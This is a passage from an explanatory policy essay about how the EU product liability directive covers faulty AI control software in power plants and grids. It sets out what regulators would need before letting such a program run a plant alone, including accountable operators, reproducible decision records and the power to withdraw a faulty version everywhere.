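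The directive also helps claimants who can't find out how a complicated system works. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can make a similar presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, since a company that can't explain its product may lose the case.

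EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. If a control program that a utility installed in 2025 caused an accident in 2027, the date of the accident would not bring the case under the new rules.

The directive offers less protection against infrastructure failures than against faulty consumer products, because only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. Someone injured when a blackout stopped a medical device might have a case against the developer of a faulty grid controller, but a company whose factory lost a day's production would not.

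It also excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover. Under those conventions, the company that runs the plant is liable without proof of fault, and its suppliers generally are not. Victims know whom to claim against, but the developer of a faulty reactor controller might owe them nothing. The company could usually recover its losses from the developer only if their contract allowed it. To deter careless developers, a nuclear regulator would need to make sure such contracts existed, or have some power over the developers itself.

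### What has to be in place besides a pass

Before a machine runs a plant alone, one company should accept responsibility for the machine's decisions. The utility is the natural choice because it already answers for the plant and decides whether to use the machine. But it may be unable to correct a program it didn't write, so it would need a contract requiring the developer to investigate and repair faults. It would also need enough insurance or assets to cover the damage a failure could cause, and a way to meet these obligations if the developer went out of business.

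The utility would have to keep records that let investigators reconstruct each decision, including the exact version of the program, its instructions, the readings it received, the tools it used, what it did and any action by the crew. If the program makes random choices, as language models often do, the records would need to capture those too. Before approval, the regulator could test the records by picking a few decisions at random and asking the utility to reproduce them. The regulator should also require a copy of the records that neither the program nor the utility can alter.

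The regulator needs the legal authority to withdraw approval from every copy of a program version at once and order plants to stop using it. Revoking one person's licence doesn't affect other operators, but a dangerous fault in one copy of a program is probably in every copy of that version. The regulator would also need an up-to-date register of which plants use which version.

Shutting down a faulty program everywhere it runs could be dangerous. If the program ran a quarter of a grid's power plants, stopping it with nobody ready to take over could cause the blackout the regulator was trying to prevent. Each plant would need a licensed crew in regular practice, or a different control system that didn't share the fault. Keeping a crew ready would reduce the expected savings from automation. But if the utilities had let their crews go, the regulator might have to let a program it knew was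 faulty keep running.
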